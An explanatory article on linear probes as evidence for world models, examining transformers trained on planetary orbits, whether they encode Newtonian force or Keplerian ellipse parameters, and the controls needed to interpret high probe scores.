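# Linear probes as evidence for world models, and the gap between what a neural network encodes and the equations it can state

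## Probes, activations and world models: the basic ideas

A linear probe is a statistical test of what a trained neural network encodes. The experimenter picks a quantity, such as the gravitational force on a planet or the contents of a square on a game board, and fits a linear formula to predict it from the network's internal numbers. When the formula predicts well, researchers often take it as evidence that the network has learned a model of the world behind its data, not just surface patterns. Researchers disagree about how much a successful probe proves. Networks trained on planetary orbits make a good test case because physicists know the right values and the equation that produces them.

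### Networks that predict the next item

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To train one to predict, engineers feed it sequences (words in a text, moves in a game, positions of a planet) and compare its output with the item that comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many millions of times. The training data contain no labels for grammar, the state of the board or gravity.

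For orbits, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, recorded where each body was at regular intervals, and trained a network with 109 million weights to continue the lists. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, cut the task down to one planet and a fixed sun. In their notation the network is a function f:

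(next x, next y) = f(current x, current y, previous x, previous y, …, first x, first y)

Both groups used a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. At each of its layers, a transformer holds a list of numbers for every item in the sequence, mixes in information from earlier items, and passes a new list to the next layer. Each of these lists is called an activation. Activations change with every input, whereas the network's weights are fixed after training. The planetary transformer in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) has 12 layers, uses lists of 768 numbers, and accepts up to 999 rows of coordinates. A single pass over a full sequence therefore produces about 12,000 lists, or some nine million numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

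A transformer's context length is the number of items it can use for one prediction. Liu and colleagues varied it between 2 and 100. With a context length of 100, the network can use the planet's whole recorded path, and with 2 it can use only the current and previous positions.

### The linear probe

To build a probe, the experimenter runs the trained network on many inputs and saves the activation h at one layer each time. Next to each activation goes the true value of the chosen quantity, which the experimenter has to know from elsewhere (in a simulation this is easy). The probe is then the formula

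prediction = Wh + b

When a probe predicts a single quantity from an activation of 768 numbers, W is a row of 768 multipliers and b is one constant, so the prediction is a weighted sum of those numbers plus b. Least squares finds the W and b that minimize the total squared difference between the predictions and the true values. If the quantity is a category, such as whether a square is empty, black or white, the probe is a linear classifier, which adds a step that turns the weighted sums into probabilities. The network stays frozen while W and b are fitted.

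The name and the general method go back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a classifier at every layer of image-recognition networks and compared the classifiers to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the same idea in language research to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and other properties of words from the lists of numbers representing them.

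A probe is kept linear so that it cannot do the hard part of the calculation itself. A flexible enough probe could work out the force from the planet's position, and its success would then reflect the probe's computation rather than the network's. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of activations, which cannot square a distance or divide by it. If that sum still gives the force, the hard part must have been done earlier, either in the network or in how the input data was prepared.

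There is also an argument that activations should encode physical quantities roughly linearly. Many networks predict the next state by adding a small update to the current one, and *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) hypothesises that a network that does this well will encode the physics behind the update almost linearly. The hypothesis is weaker when the dynamics are strongly curved. So when a linear probe fails, the quantity may be absent, or it may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

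### Scores, and the data behind them

The usual score for a probe is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1. A probe no better than always guessing the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. High values are easy to misread because a small rise in R² can mean a large drop in error. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the typical error tenfold, from about a third of the quantity's standard deviation (its usual spread) to about 3 per cent of it.

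Some studies instead report correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For a least-squares fit evaluated on the data it was fitted to, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an R² of 0.81. On new data, R² can be lower than the squared correlation. For example, predictions that are all double the true value correlate perfectly with it but have an R² of zero or below.

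A probe on 768 numbers has 769 adjustable values, and with that many examples or fewer it can usually reproduce any set of targets exactly, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that readings from such a probe would be meaningless. Experimenters therefore fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on another part, the held-out data. A quantity is decodable if a probe can predict it on held-out data. With orbits it is safer to hold out whole orbits than scattered points, since neighbouring points on one orbit are nearly identical. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) is a recent example of careful practice. It fits a least-squares probe, with a penalty on large multipliers, to frozen activations, and counts a variable as present only if the probe's held-out score beats the scores from comparison networks by a preset margin.

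Held-out data usually come from the same range as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test goes beyond that range. Liu and colleagues generated orbits from 0.5 to 2 units in size (half the ellipse's longer diameter), so an orbit of 5 units would be such a test. A curve fitted to the smaller orbits may fail at 5 units, even though the physical law still holds there. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks will pass such tests if they have learned the mechanism behind the data, but not if they have only fitted a curve.

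### Two descriptions of an orbit

Under Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion, published between 1609 and 1621, each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, a line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the orbit's size. Several quantities that describe the ellipse stay constant as the planet moves. The semi-major axis a is half the ellipse's longer diameter, and the semi-minor axis b is half its shorter one. Eccentricity, e = √(1 − b²/a²), is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer and thinner. The Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector points from the Sun towards the planet's point of closest approach, and its length is proportional to the eccentricity, so it gives both how stretched the orbit is and which way it points.

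Isaac Newton's account, published in 1687, starts from force. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant of nature. Acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes, is force divided by mass. The planet's own mass therefore cancels, and its acceleration is GM/r² towards a sun of mass M. Unlike the constants of the ellipse, this value changes all the time. On an orbit of eccentricity 0.8, the most elongated that Liu and colleagues used, the planet is nine times farther from the sun at its farthest point than at its closest, and the force there is 81 times weaker.

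The two accounts suggest two ways to predict the next position. A Keplerian predictor fits an ellipse to the path so far and continues the curve. A Newtonian predictor needs much less history. Two successive positions give the velocity, the current position gives the acceleration, and for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δt²

This is why a context length of 2 is enough in principle. For ordinary orbits both methods give the right answer, so accurate predictions don't show which one a network has learned, if either. Liu and colleagues probed their transformers for both sets of quantities, and which set the probes recovered more clearly depended on the context length.

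Vafa and colleagues point out that Kepler's geometry predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not explain them or carry over to other problems. They ask whether a network that predicts orbits has the same limitations.

### What counts as a world model

The phrase "world model" often means an entire network that engineers build to simulate an environment, especially in research on game-playing and robotics. In arguments about probes, it means something that may or may not have formed inside a network trained only to predict. Two recent papers define this second sense exactly, but they take opposite approaches.

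Vafa and colleagues define a domain's world model as a set of possible states together with a mapping φ that assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. The state is the information that determines what happens next. In the board game Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Many lists of moves lead to the same board, and φ maps them all to that board. For orbits, the input is a list of past positions, and the state consists of the masses, relative velocities and relative positions of the bodies. A task fits the world model if its correct answer y depends on the input only through the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

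This definition does not refer to the inside of a network. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted positions on held-out orbits with an R² above 0.9999, but they still considered it an open question whether the network had a world model. To answer it, they examined how the network extrapolates after fine-tuning, which is further training of its weights on a new task.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, begin with the network. Cut it at one layer. The first part, f₁, turns the input into an activation, and the second part, f₂, turns the activation into the output. The input comes from the world through some process of observation, α, which might be a camera or a simulator's log of positions. The activation contains a world model if there is a function g that reads a simplified description of the world out of it, and this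 reading agrees with a description φ made directly from the world:

g(f₁(α(world))) = φ(world)

If g is linear, it is a linear probe, and the equation describes a probe with a perfect score. (In practice Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.)

The definition so far admits almost anything, because a complicated enough g could extract a description from activations that hold it only in scrambled form. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ to belong to classes of simple functions fixed in advance. They add three more conditions for a world model, and the orbit example illustrates each.

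A world model counts as "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could compute it directly from the input. If the input consists of plain coordinates, a planet's position fails this test because it is already in the input. Velocity also fails, because it is roughly the difference between two successive positions divided by the time step, which is a weighted sum of inputs. Force is a better candidate, because no weighted sum of two positions gives an inverse-square force across orbits of different sizes. But if the input includes three or more positions, a weighted sum already approximates the acceleration when the time steps are short.

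A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could read it from the output. This excludes quantities the task requires, such as sentiment in a network trained to label sentiment. On a strict reading, force meets this condition because it can't be computed as a weighted sum of the next position alone. But rearranging the formula for the next position gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A transformer that carries its inputs forward and predicts accurately therefore has nearly everything a linear probe for force needs, so force is an easier target than it first appears.

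The last condition is that the world model be causal, meaning that some aspect of the output depends on it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One number inside the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and when researchers set that number themselves, the tone of the generated text changed to match.

The same network can have a world model under one definition but not the other. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that plays out tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table. Under their definition, it has no model of the game, however well it predicts. Conversely, a network could meet all their conditions on its original task but lack what Vafa and colleagues care about, the ability to extrapolate well to a new task.

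The definitions all focus on the state. Li and colleagues explicitly leave the effects of actions to later work. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also requires the internal state to change over time in a way that predicts what follows, and to reflect the consequences of actions where there are any. A definition for physics can hardly leave out the rules of change. A world model in the full sense is an internal representation of the state behind the data and the rules by which that state changes, and the network's predictions must depend on this representation.

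### Three questions for the evidence

A probe score tests only part of what a world model in that full sense requires. It measures whether a quantity can be decoded from the network's activations. Whether the network uses the quantity, and whether the network or anyone studying it can state the law, are separate questions.

A good held-out probe score shows that a quantity can be decoded from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. The network uses a decodable quantity when changing its value inside the network changes the output as that quantity should. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the network are trained separately, so the probe's success leaves open whether the network's own predictions involve the property at all. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, studied networks trained on mechanical and other physical systems in which energy was decodable with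 an R² of about 1, yet overwriting it left the next-state prediction essentially unchanged.

Newton's law is a governing equation, a formula relating quantities that holds across all cases of a system. A network could encode the correct force at every point of every orbit, and use it, while outputting only coordinates and never stating the law. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own transformers do not output Newton's equations, and add that their probes could find force only because the experimenters knew to look for it.

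## Reading gravity out of a transformer trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer that predicted planetary positions very accurately, but after fine-tuning it on forces, they recovered a different law of gravitation from each slice of the data. Liu and colleagues wanted to know what kept such a network from representing force. They changed, in turn, the form in which the network receives coordinates, the noise in its training inputs, and the number of past positions it can use. Changing the number of past positions gave them two kinds of network, which they call Newtonian and Keplerian.

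### From coordinate tokens to continuous positions

Vafa and colleagues treated orbits like text. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of units called tokens and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. To turn positions into tokens, they divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide, separately for x and y. The embeddings start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those of distant bins, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

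To check how well it had done so, Liu and colleagues took the trained weights that Vafa and colleagues had released and fitted a linear probe from each bin's embedding to the bin's coordinate. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. Because the bins span 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. A circular orbit passed through the probe came out as four blurred clusters, one per quadrant, with the order inside each cluster mostly lost. The R² of 0.86 may also be slightly inflated, because a probe with 768 multipliers, fitted to 7,000 random embeddings and scored on the same ones, would reach about 0.11 by chance.

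Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a deal breaker. They argue that a network that doesn't represent where two bodies are can't compute the distance between them, or the force. But the embeddings are only the first step of the computation, and later layers can repair a bad map. *The Observer Effect in World Models* repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and found that a linear probe on a deep layer predicted force with a correlation of 0.91. The original network also predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, which would be hard to do if its later layers represented space as poorly as its embeddings.

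To find out what a good map needs, Liu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbital motion. They varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, and the shortfall from a perfect map followed a simple rule:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall 2.5 times larger, and offsetting this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Lengthening the embeddings beyond eight numbers barely helped. With 7,000 bins, the benefit of more data shrank as the dataset approached 100 million tokens. Cutting the bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

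Fewer bins also mean coarser positions, so Liu and colleagues dropped tokens for their main experiment. Their network takes x and y as plain numbers, so the map of space is in the input from the start. It also outputs plain numbers, and training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and true positions.

Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem with continuous coordinates to long forecasts, in which the network takes its own predictions as input. Ordinary training uses only exact positions as input, so the network doesn't learn to recover from slightly wrong ones. Small errors then grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. Noisy context learning addresses this by adding random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the target exact.

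They tested this by giving each network 50 positions and having it generate the next 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, because errors accumulated with less noise and more noise obscured the signal. Continuous coordinates with a tuned noise level outperformed tokens with a tuned number of bins at every training set size. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than tokens on the largest training sets, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had seen.

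### Force at short context, ellipses at long context

In the main experiment's data, a planet orbits a sun fixed at the origin, in units where GM = 1. Each orbit supplies 100 positions at intervals of Δt = 0.2, so a circular orbit of radius 1 takes about 31 steps. Orbits vary in size, elongation and orientation, but all start at the planet's closest approach to the sun.

Even with continuous coordinates and noisy contexts, a transformer with a long context did not represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues then cut the context length to 2 positions, the minimum for a Newtonian prediction. They probed the inputs and outputs of every attention block (the part of a layer that mixes in earlier positions) and every feed-forward block (the part that transforms each position's list separately). They also probed the numbers inside the feed-forward blocks. For each quantity, they report the best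 R² anywhere in the network.

| Context length | Force: magnitude and x, y components | Ellipse: a, b and Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues name the two networks based on this table. With two positions, the network has too little history to trace an ellipse point by point, and force is the quantity that a probe recovers almost perfectly. They conclude that it works as a Newtonian predictor, internally computing forces. With 100 positions, the probe recovers the shape and direction of the ellipse almost perfectly, so they conclude that the network works as a Keplerian predictor, internally computing orbit parameters.

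The probes support something weaker. Force depends only on the planet's current position, which both networks receive. The ellipse, too, is fixed by two positions in principle, because they give the distance r and, with a small correction for the curve of the path, the speed v. The size of the orbit then follows from

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM

Both networks therefore contain the information for both descriptions, but they differ in how accurately a weighted sum of activations can recover it. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations, so they did not test whether either network's forecasts depend on the quantities they found.

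Liu does not regard the Keplerian network as a failure. In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares it with a person who can catch a ball without knowing any physics. The catcher extends the curve of the ball's flight instead of integrating an equation of motion, which is as accurate for that purpose and takes much less computation. Liu concludes that world models are not unique, because several different models may do equally well when a network has only one narrow task. More varied tasks could distinguish them, since Newton's laws still apply to chaotic motion, where ellipses are no help.

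Liu and colleagues, who presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describe it less cautiously in their summary for lay readers. They write that the network with the right assumptions "begins to infer the underlying gravitational forces".

### Why the ellipse network forecasts better

The Newtonian network, which computes a force from two points, forecasts less accurately than the network that fits a curve to the whole path. Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave lower errors over many future steps, which they attribute to the curve fit tolerating noise better.

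A calculation that is not from the paper shows how large the effect can be. If every position has an error of 0.1, the noise level that worked best in training, then a velocity computed from two positions 0.2 time units apart is off by about 0.7, on a circular orbit where the true speed is 1. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions with the same noise reduces the typical error of the fitted position to about 0.014, because the fit uses 200 coordinates to estimate only four numbers (size, elongation, orientation and timing). In a long forecast, the network's own mistakes act as the noise, and a network that can use a long stretch of the path has more data for correcting them.

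A network can therefore encode force more precisely and still predict worse. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* similarly found, in experiments that built physics into training, that a better estimate of local acceleration did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable. This counts against the idea that a good predictor should end up with Newtonian representations. Nothing in this task favors them during gradient descent (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and Liu and colleagues obtained them by removing the longer history from the network's input.

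Liu acknowledges that strictly limiting context can hurt performance on other tasks. A network that generates video, for example, has to remember what was in the scene much earlier. Liu suggests a mixed design, in which some attention heads (the units that look up earlier positions) use only recent positions, from which they could compute rates of change, while others can also use much earlier ones.

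### How much of the force comes free with the prediction

To judge how strongly a force probe score of 0.999 suggests that the network has learned gravity, we need to know what a network would score if it only predicted the next position well. The calculation below is not in the paper, but it needs only Liu and colleagues' settings.

Rearranging the Newtonian formula for the next position gives an acceleration of approximately

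(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

Take the circular orbit of radius 1, with the planet now at (1, 0). One step earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199), and one step later it will be at (0.980, 0.199). The y terms cancel. Before rounding, the x terms give

(0.98007 − 2 + 0.98007) / 0.04 = −0.997

The true acceleration is −1, so the formula is off by a third of 1 per cent. Its error is at most 3 per cent for circular orbits of every size in the data.

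Because the formula is a weighted sum, a linear probe can produce the force components from any layer that holds the two inputs and an accurate prediction, even if the network never represents force. (For a planet of unit mass, force and acceleration are numerically equal.) Such layers are likely near the end of a transformer, because each block adds its output to a running total instead of overwriting it. *The Observer Effect in World Models* supports its hypothesis about linear encoding with a related result that low prediction error by itself helps limit how large a linear probe's error can be.

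Liao and Cao call a quantity "output-entangled" if it is roughly a weighted sum of the output coordinates plus a constant. They warn that editing such a quantity inside the network changes the output for purely algebraic reasons. Force components don't quite fit this definition, because their formula also uses the two input positions. But when the inputs are fixed, the implied force changes in proportion to any shift in the predicted position, so an intervention on force would have much the same problem.

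How far does this explanation go? It has three weak points, and they count in favour of Liu and colleagues.

The formula divides by Δt² = 0.04, so it multiplies any error in the next position by 25 and any error in the current position by 50. A prediction that is wrong by 0.01, too little to see on a plot of the orbit, puts the force off by 0.25, a quarter of its true value. Only a very accurate network would therefore encode the force components as a by-product of predicting the next position. Liu and colleagues do not state how much noise they used when training the networks they probed. If it was 0.1, the network given two positions would have learned to rely less on its inputs, and its predictions would probably be too imprecise for this method to reach 0.999.

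Liu and colleagues also decoded the magnitude of the force, at about 0.999. The magnitude is √(Fx² + Fy²), and no weighted sum of positions can produce it. Between two points on opposite sides of the sun on a circular orbit, every coordinate changes sign, so any weighted sum of the coordinates also changes sign, apart from any constant term, while the magnitude stays the same. Since the orbits in the data point in all directions, the best weighted sum of the three positions would explain essentially none of the variation in magnitude. The network must therefore have computed a nonlinear function of distance.

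That could be a real step in the prediction, since the sun's pull depends on distance and the network has to account for it. It could also be a by-product. A feed-forward block computes hundreds of different curved functions of its inputs. With only four input numbers (two positions, two coordinates each), a weighted sum of those functions may come close to many smooth functions of distance, whether or not they help predict orbits. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a comparison with a network that has the same structure but has not learned to predict orbits.

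The last weak point is tight, elongated orbits. The smallest and most stretched orbit in the data, with a = 0.5 and e = 0.8, brings the planet within 0.1 of the sun, where the true acceleration is −100. The planet moves so fast there that one step of 0.2 later it is about 0.41 from the sun, four times as far away, and the formula gives about −19. Orbits smaller than 0.8 with an eccentricity above 0.6 make up only one in twenty of the data but account for nearly half the variance of the force components. Even the least extreme of them has an error of about 20 per cent at closest approach. Over the full range of orbits, the formula alone would therefore fall well short of an R² of 0.999. If Liu and colleagues' score covers that full range, the probe found more than the algebra of the next step.

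The same close pass is also a reason to doubt the label "Newtonian". A textbook simulation would move the planet by its last displacement plus acceleration × Δt². When the planet is 0.1 from the sun, with an acceleration of −100, this would send it 3.5 units out to the far side, even though its orbit never takes it farther than 0.9 from the sun. A network that predicts these passes correctly can't be using this rule with the force at the current position, so it must have learned another rule that allows for how the force changes during the step. A probe might decode the force perfectly during a close pass even if the network doesn't use that value to make its prediction.

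These passes would be a good test for a probe fitted only on wide, round orbits. If the network predicts the tight orbits accurately, the probe's output where the true force is −100 and the formula gives −19 should show which of the two the probe recovers from the network.

Liu and colleagues' layer-by-layer results bear on the question but don't settle it. In an appendix, they plot scores at every layer for a longer list of quantities, including the distance r, its powers r², 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³, the direction of the force, and the planet's current position. If the network builds force from its parts, the inverse powers of distance should become decodable before the prediction is complete, whereas force recovered from the prediction should become decodable only once the prediction is there. They draw no conclusion about the order in which the quantities become decodable. The list also omits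 velocity, the previous position and the predicted next position, and a reader would need the last two to check the finite-difference explanation. The unit vector along the line between sun and planet appears in both the Keplerian list, as an orbital quantity, and the Newtonian list, as the direction of the force.

### Whether 0.9 and 0.999 differ in kind

The claim that there are two world models depends on treating a quantity as present when its probe score is 0.999 and only partly present when it is 0.9. The typical error is ten times larger at 0.9, but that is a difference of degree and need not come from two different mechanisms.

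According to the finite-difference formula, errors of about 0.009 per coordinate in the next position would limit the R² for a force component to 0.9 on the circular orbit of radius 1, and errors of about 0.0009 would limit it to 0.999. Two networks using the same internal method could therefore produce the two force-component scores in the table if one encoded positions ten times more precisely than the other. Because a few tight orbits account for so much of the variance, a score of 0.9 might also come from a network that encodes force almost perfectly on most orbits but badly on the close passes. Breaking down the errors by orbit would distinguish these two explanations.

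Other researchers treat scores in this range as a success. *The Observer Effect in World Models* counts a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, as recovery of Newton's inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues' network with 100 positions scored higher on force, but they classify it as Keplerian. The tests differ, because the first used orbits outside the training range. Neither group has a principled threshold for when a quantity counts as represented.

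A sudden switch between the two patterns would be better evidence of a difference in kind. Liu and colleagues trained networks with intermediate context lengths. They describe the change as a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing, and Liu calls it sharp. In the appendix, however, they describe networks becoming progressively more Keplerian and less Newtonian as the context grows. (One figure caption there reverses the direction, apparently by mistake.) One would expect such a steady trend if the network gradually shifts from one set of features to another, and it gives no natural point at which to change the label.

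The crossover itself holds up better against the objections above. The short-context network scores higher on force and the long-context network scores higher on ellipses, whereas a network that was simply more precise should score higher on both. Changing the context length therefore changes what is easy to read from the network, beyond what a general gain or loss of accuracy would explain.

A small follow-up suggests that the direction of the effect is more robust than its size. In a personal project, *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, Yang (2026) reused the same kind of probes and subtracted the average ellipse score from the average force score. At a context length of 100, the difference was −0.273. Since R² can't exceed 1, the average force score was at most about 0.73, noticeably lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues report.

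Yang then tried to move the transformer back towards encoding force by attaching a second network designed to compute relations between pairs of bodies. The transformer made little use of this network when it was optional. When Yang added the second network's output directly to the transformer's input, the difference shrank to −0.115, and the force components became decodable at 0.86 and 0.88. Yang interprets this as a shift towards a Newtonian representation. The result is weaker evidence than Liu and colleagues', however, because the input now contains features built from the relation between sun and planet, and the probe may only be recovering those features.

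### Two limits the authors concede

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge their method reveals is "implicit", because the network never outputs Newton's equations. Even a perfect probe adds only a list of multipliers that turns activations into force values, one position at a time. The experimenters supplied the formula relating force to distance, first in the simulator that generated the data and again when they computed the probe's targets.

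The other limit is that the experimenter must know what to look for. Liu and colleagues tested for force and for the parameters of ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described orbits in those terms. If the network with 100 positions relied on a third description that no physicist has written down, these probes would not have found it, and the network might have scored high on ellipses only because that description is closely related to them. Liu wonders whether AI systems already hold physical theories unlike ours.

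Liu and colleagues propose, but did not build, an extra component for a fully autonomous "AI physicist" that would search the activations for simple relationships and write them as equations. It could be a second network that interprets the first, or a symbolic regression module, which looks for a short formula that fits the numbers. Earlier systems have recovered physical laws from data, but mostly with specialist designs in tightly controlled settings. Liu and colleagues describe getting clean laws out of a general-purpose network as a challenging and urgent problem.

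## Controls: what else can produce a high probe score

A force score of 0.999 is evidence about a network only if a network that had learned nothing about force would have scored lower. A probe can also score well because it has too many parameters, computes the answer itself, can easily recover the answer from information already in the input, or detects a different quantity that correlates with the target. Most of the checks for these problems come from research on language, but they also apply to orbits with some adjustment.

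### More multipliers than the data can pin down

Suppose an experimenter fits a probe with 768 multipliers and a constant to 1,000 examples whose labels are random numbers. The expected R² on those examples is 768/999, or about 0.77, because each extra multiplier lets least squares fit a little more of the noise. On new examples, the same probe does much worse than guessing the mean. If the activations are normally distributed, its squared error is about 4.3 times as large, which gives an R² of about −3.3.

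The damage is greatest when the probe has about as many multipliers as training examples. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict the year from the list of numbers representing each year word, and gave the probes more and more of those numbers. When the count reached the number of training examples, the training error quickly vanished and the test error peaked.

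Held-out data exposes this kind of success, and so does shuffling the targets. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled their targets at random ten times, refitted the probe each time, and reported

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real targets) ÷ (error on the shuffled targets)

A value of 0 means the probe does no better on the real targets than on shuffled ones. The measure suits continuous quantities such as coordinates or forces.

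### Probes that learn the answers themselves

A probe can score well on held-out data by memorising facts that recur there. For example, the word "the" has the same part of speech in nearly every sentence. If a probe can identify "the" from an activation and has memorised its part of speech, it will nearly always label the word correctly in new sentences, whether or not the network represents grammar.

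Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can score by memorising. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at every occurrence. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

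| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probes in the table are small neural networks with one hidden layer. The one with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags, but it could also memorise random tags for most words. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably reduce this memorising. Using a linear probe reduces it but does not prevent it, since the linear probe still got 71 per cent of the random tags right.

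Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer is slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it.

Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties that don't belong to single words. For orbits, the closest equivalent to a word is a whole orbit, because the ellipse's a and b are the same at every point along it. An experimenter could give each orbit a random number, train the probe to predict it, and test the probe at held-out points of the same orbits. If the probe succeeded, it would be recognising individual orbits, and its scores for a and b would be suspect. Holding out whole orbits removes the problem, since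 nothing in the data predicts a new orbit's random number.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to more recent language models. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

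In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue against using selectivity to choose probes. They point out that a lookup table with no learned weights is the best possible solution to a control task, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

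*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, was misleading. It replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model, and this method got 74.5 per cent of random tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. Using selectivity this way assumes that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. But a random tag is a function of the word, and the network's activations encode the word, so they can contribute to that success.

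### Counting bits instead of errors

A probe can even score higher on random labels than on real ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo's bottom layer, which represents each word without its context. Their probe got 96.3 per cent of random tags right but only 93.7 per cent of real part-of-speech tags. A word's random tag is the same in every context, while its real tag can change ("love" can be a noun or a verb).

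They propose measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compression, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at a probability of 0.5, and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. They refit the probe after every batch until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

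description length = (cost of the first batch) − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe fitted to earlier batches)

A pattern that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. If the probe has to memorise each word's tag separately, its early predictions are poor and the code is long. At the bottom layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302, although the probe was more accurate on the random tags. At the next layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. Voita and Titov repeated the bottom-layer comparison with ten probe designs. Description length gave the right order for all ten, but accuracy did so for only two.

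A second version of the code directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes units that add more bits than they save. The bottom-layer probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and kept 33 and 49 units for real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for random tags. *Pareto Probing* (2020) also argues for reporting accuracy alongside the probe's complexity, and shows that researchers can game either number on its own.

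For force, a simple equivalent would be to plot the held-out R² against the number of orbits used to fit the probe. If 20 orbits are enough for an R² of 0.999, the force is much more accessible than if the probe needs 20,000.

### Information the input already contains

Pimentel and colleagues also make a more basic objection. A network's activations are a fixed function of its input, and processing data cannot add information about anything outside it. Write I(T; S) for the mutual information between a property T and a sentence S, which is how much knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the property. For the activations R computed from that sentence,

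I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, someone could in principle recover each sentence from its activations, so the activations contain as much information as the raw text. A perfect probe would then score the same on both, and its score would depend only on the language and provide no evidence about the network.

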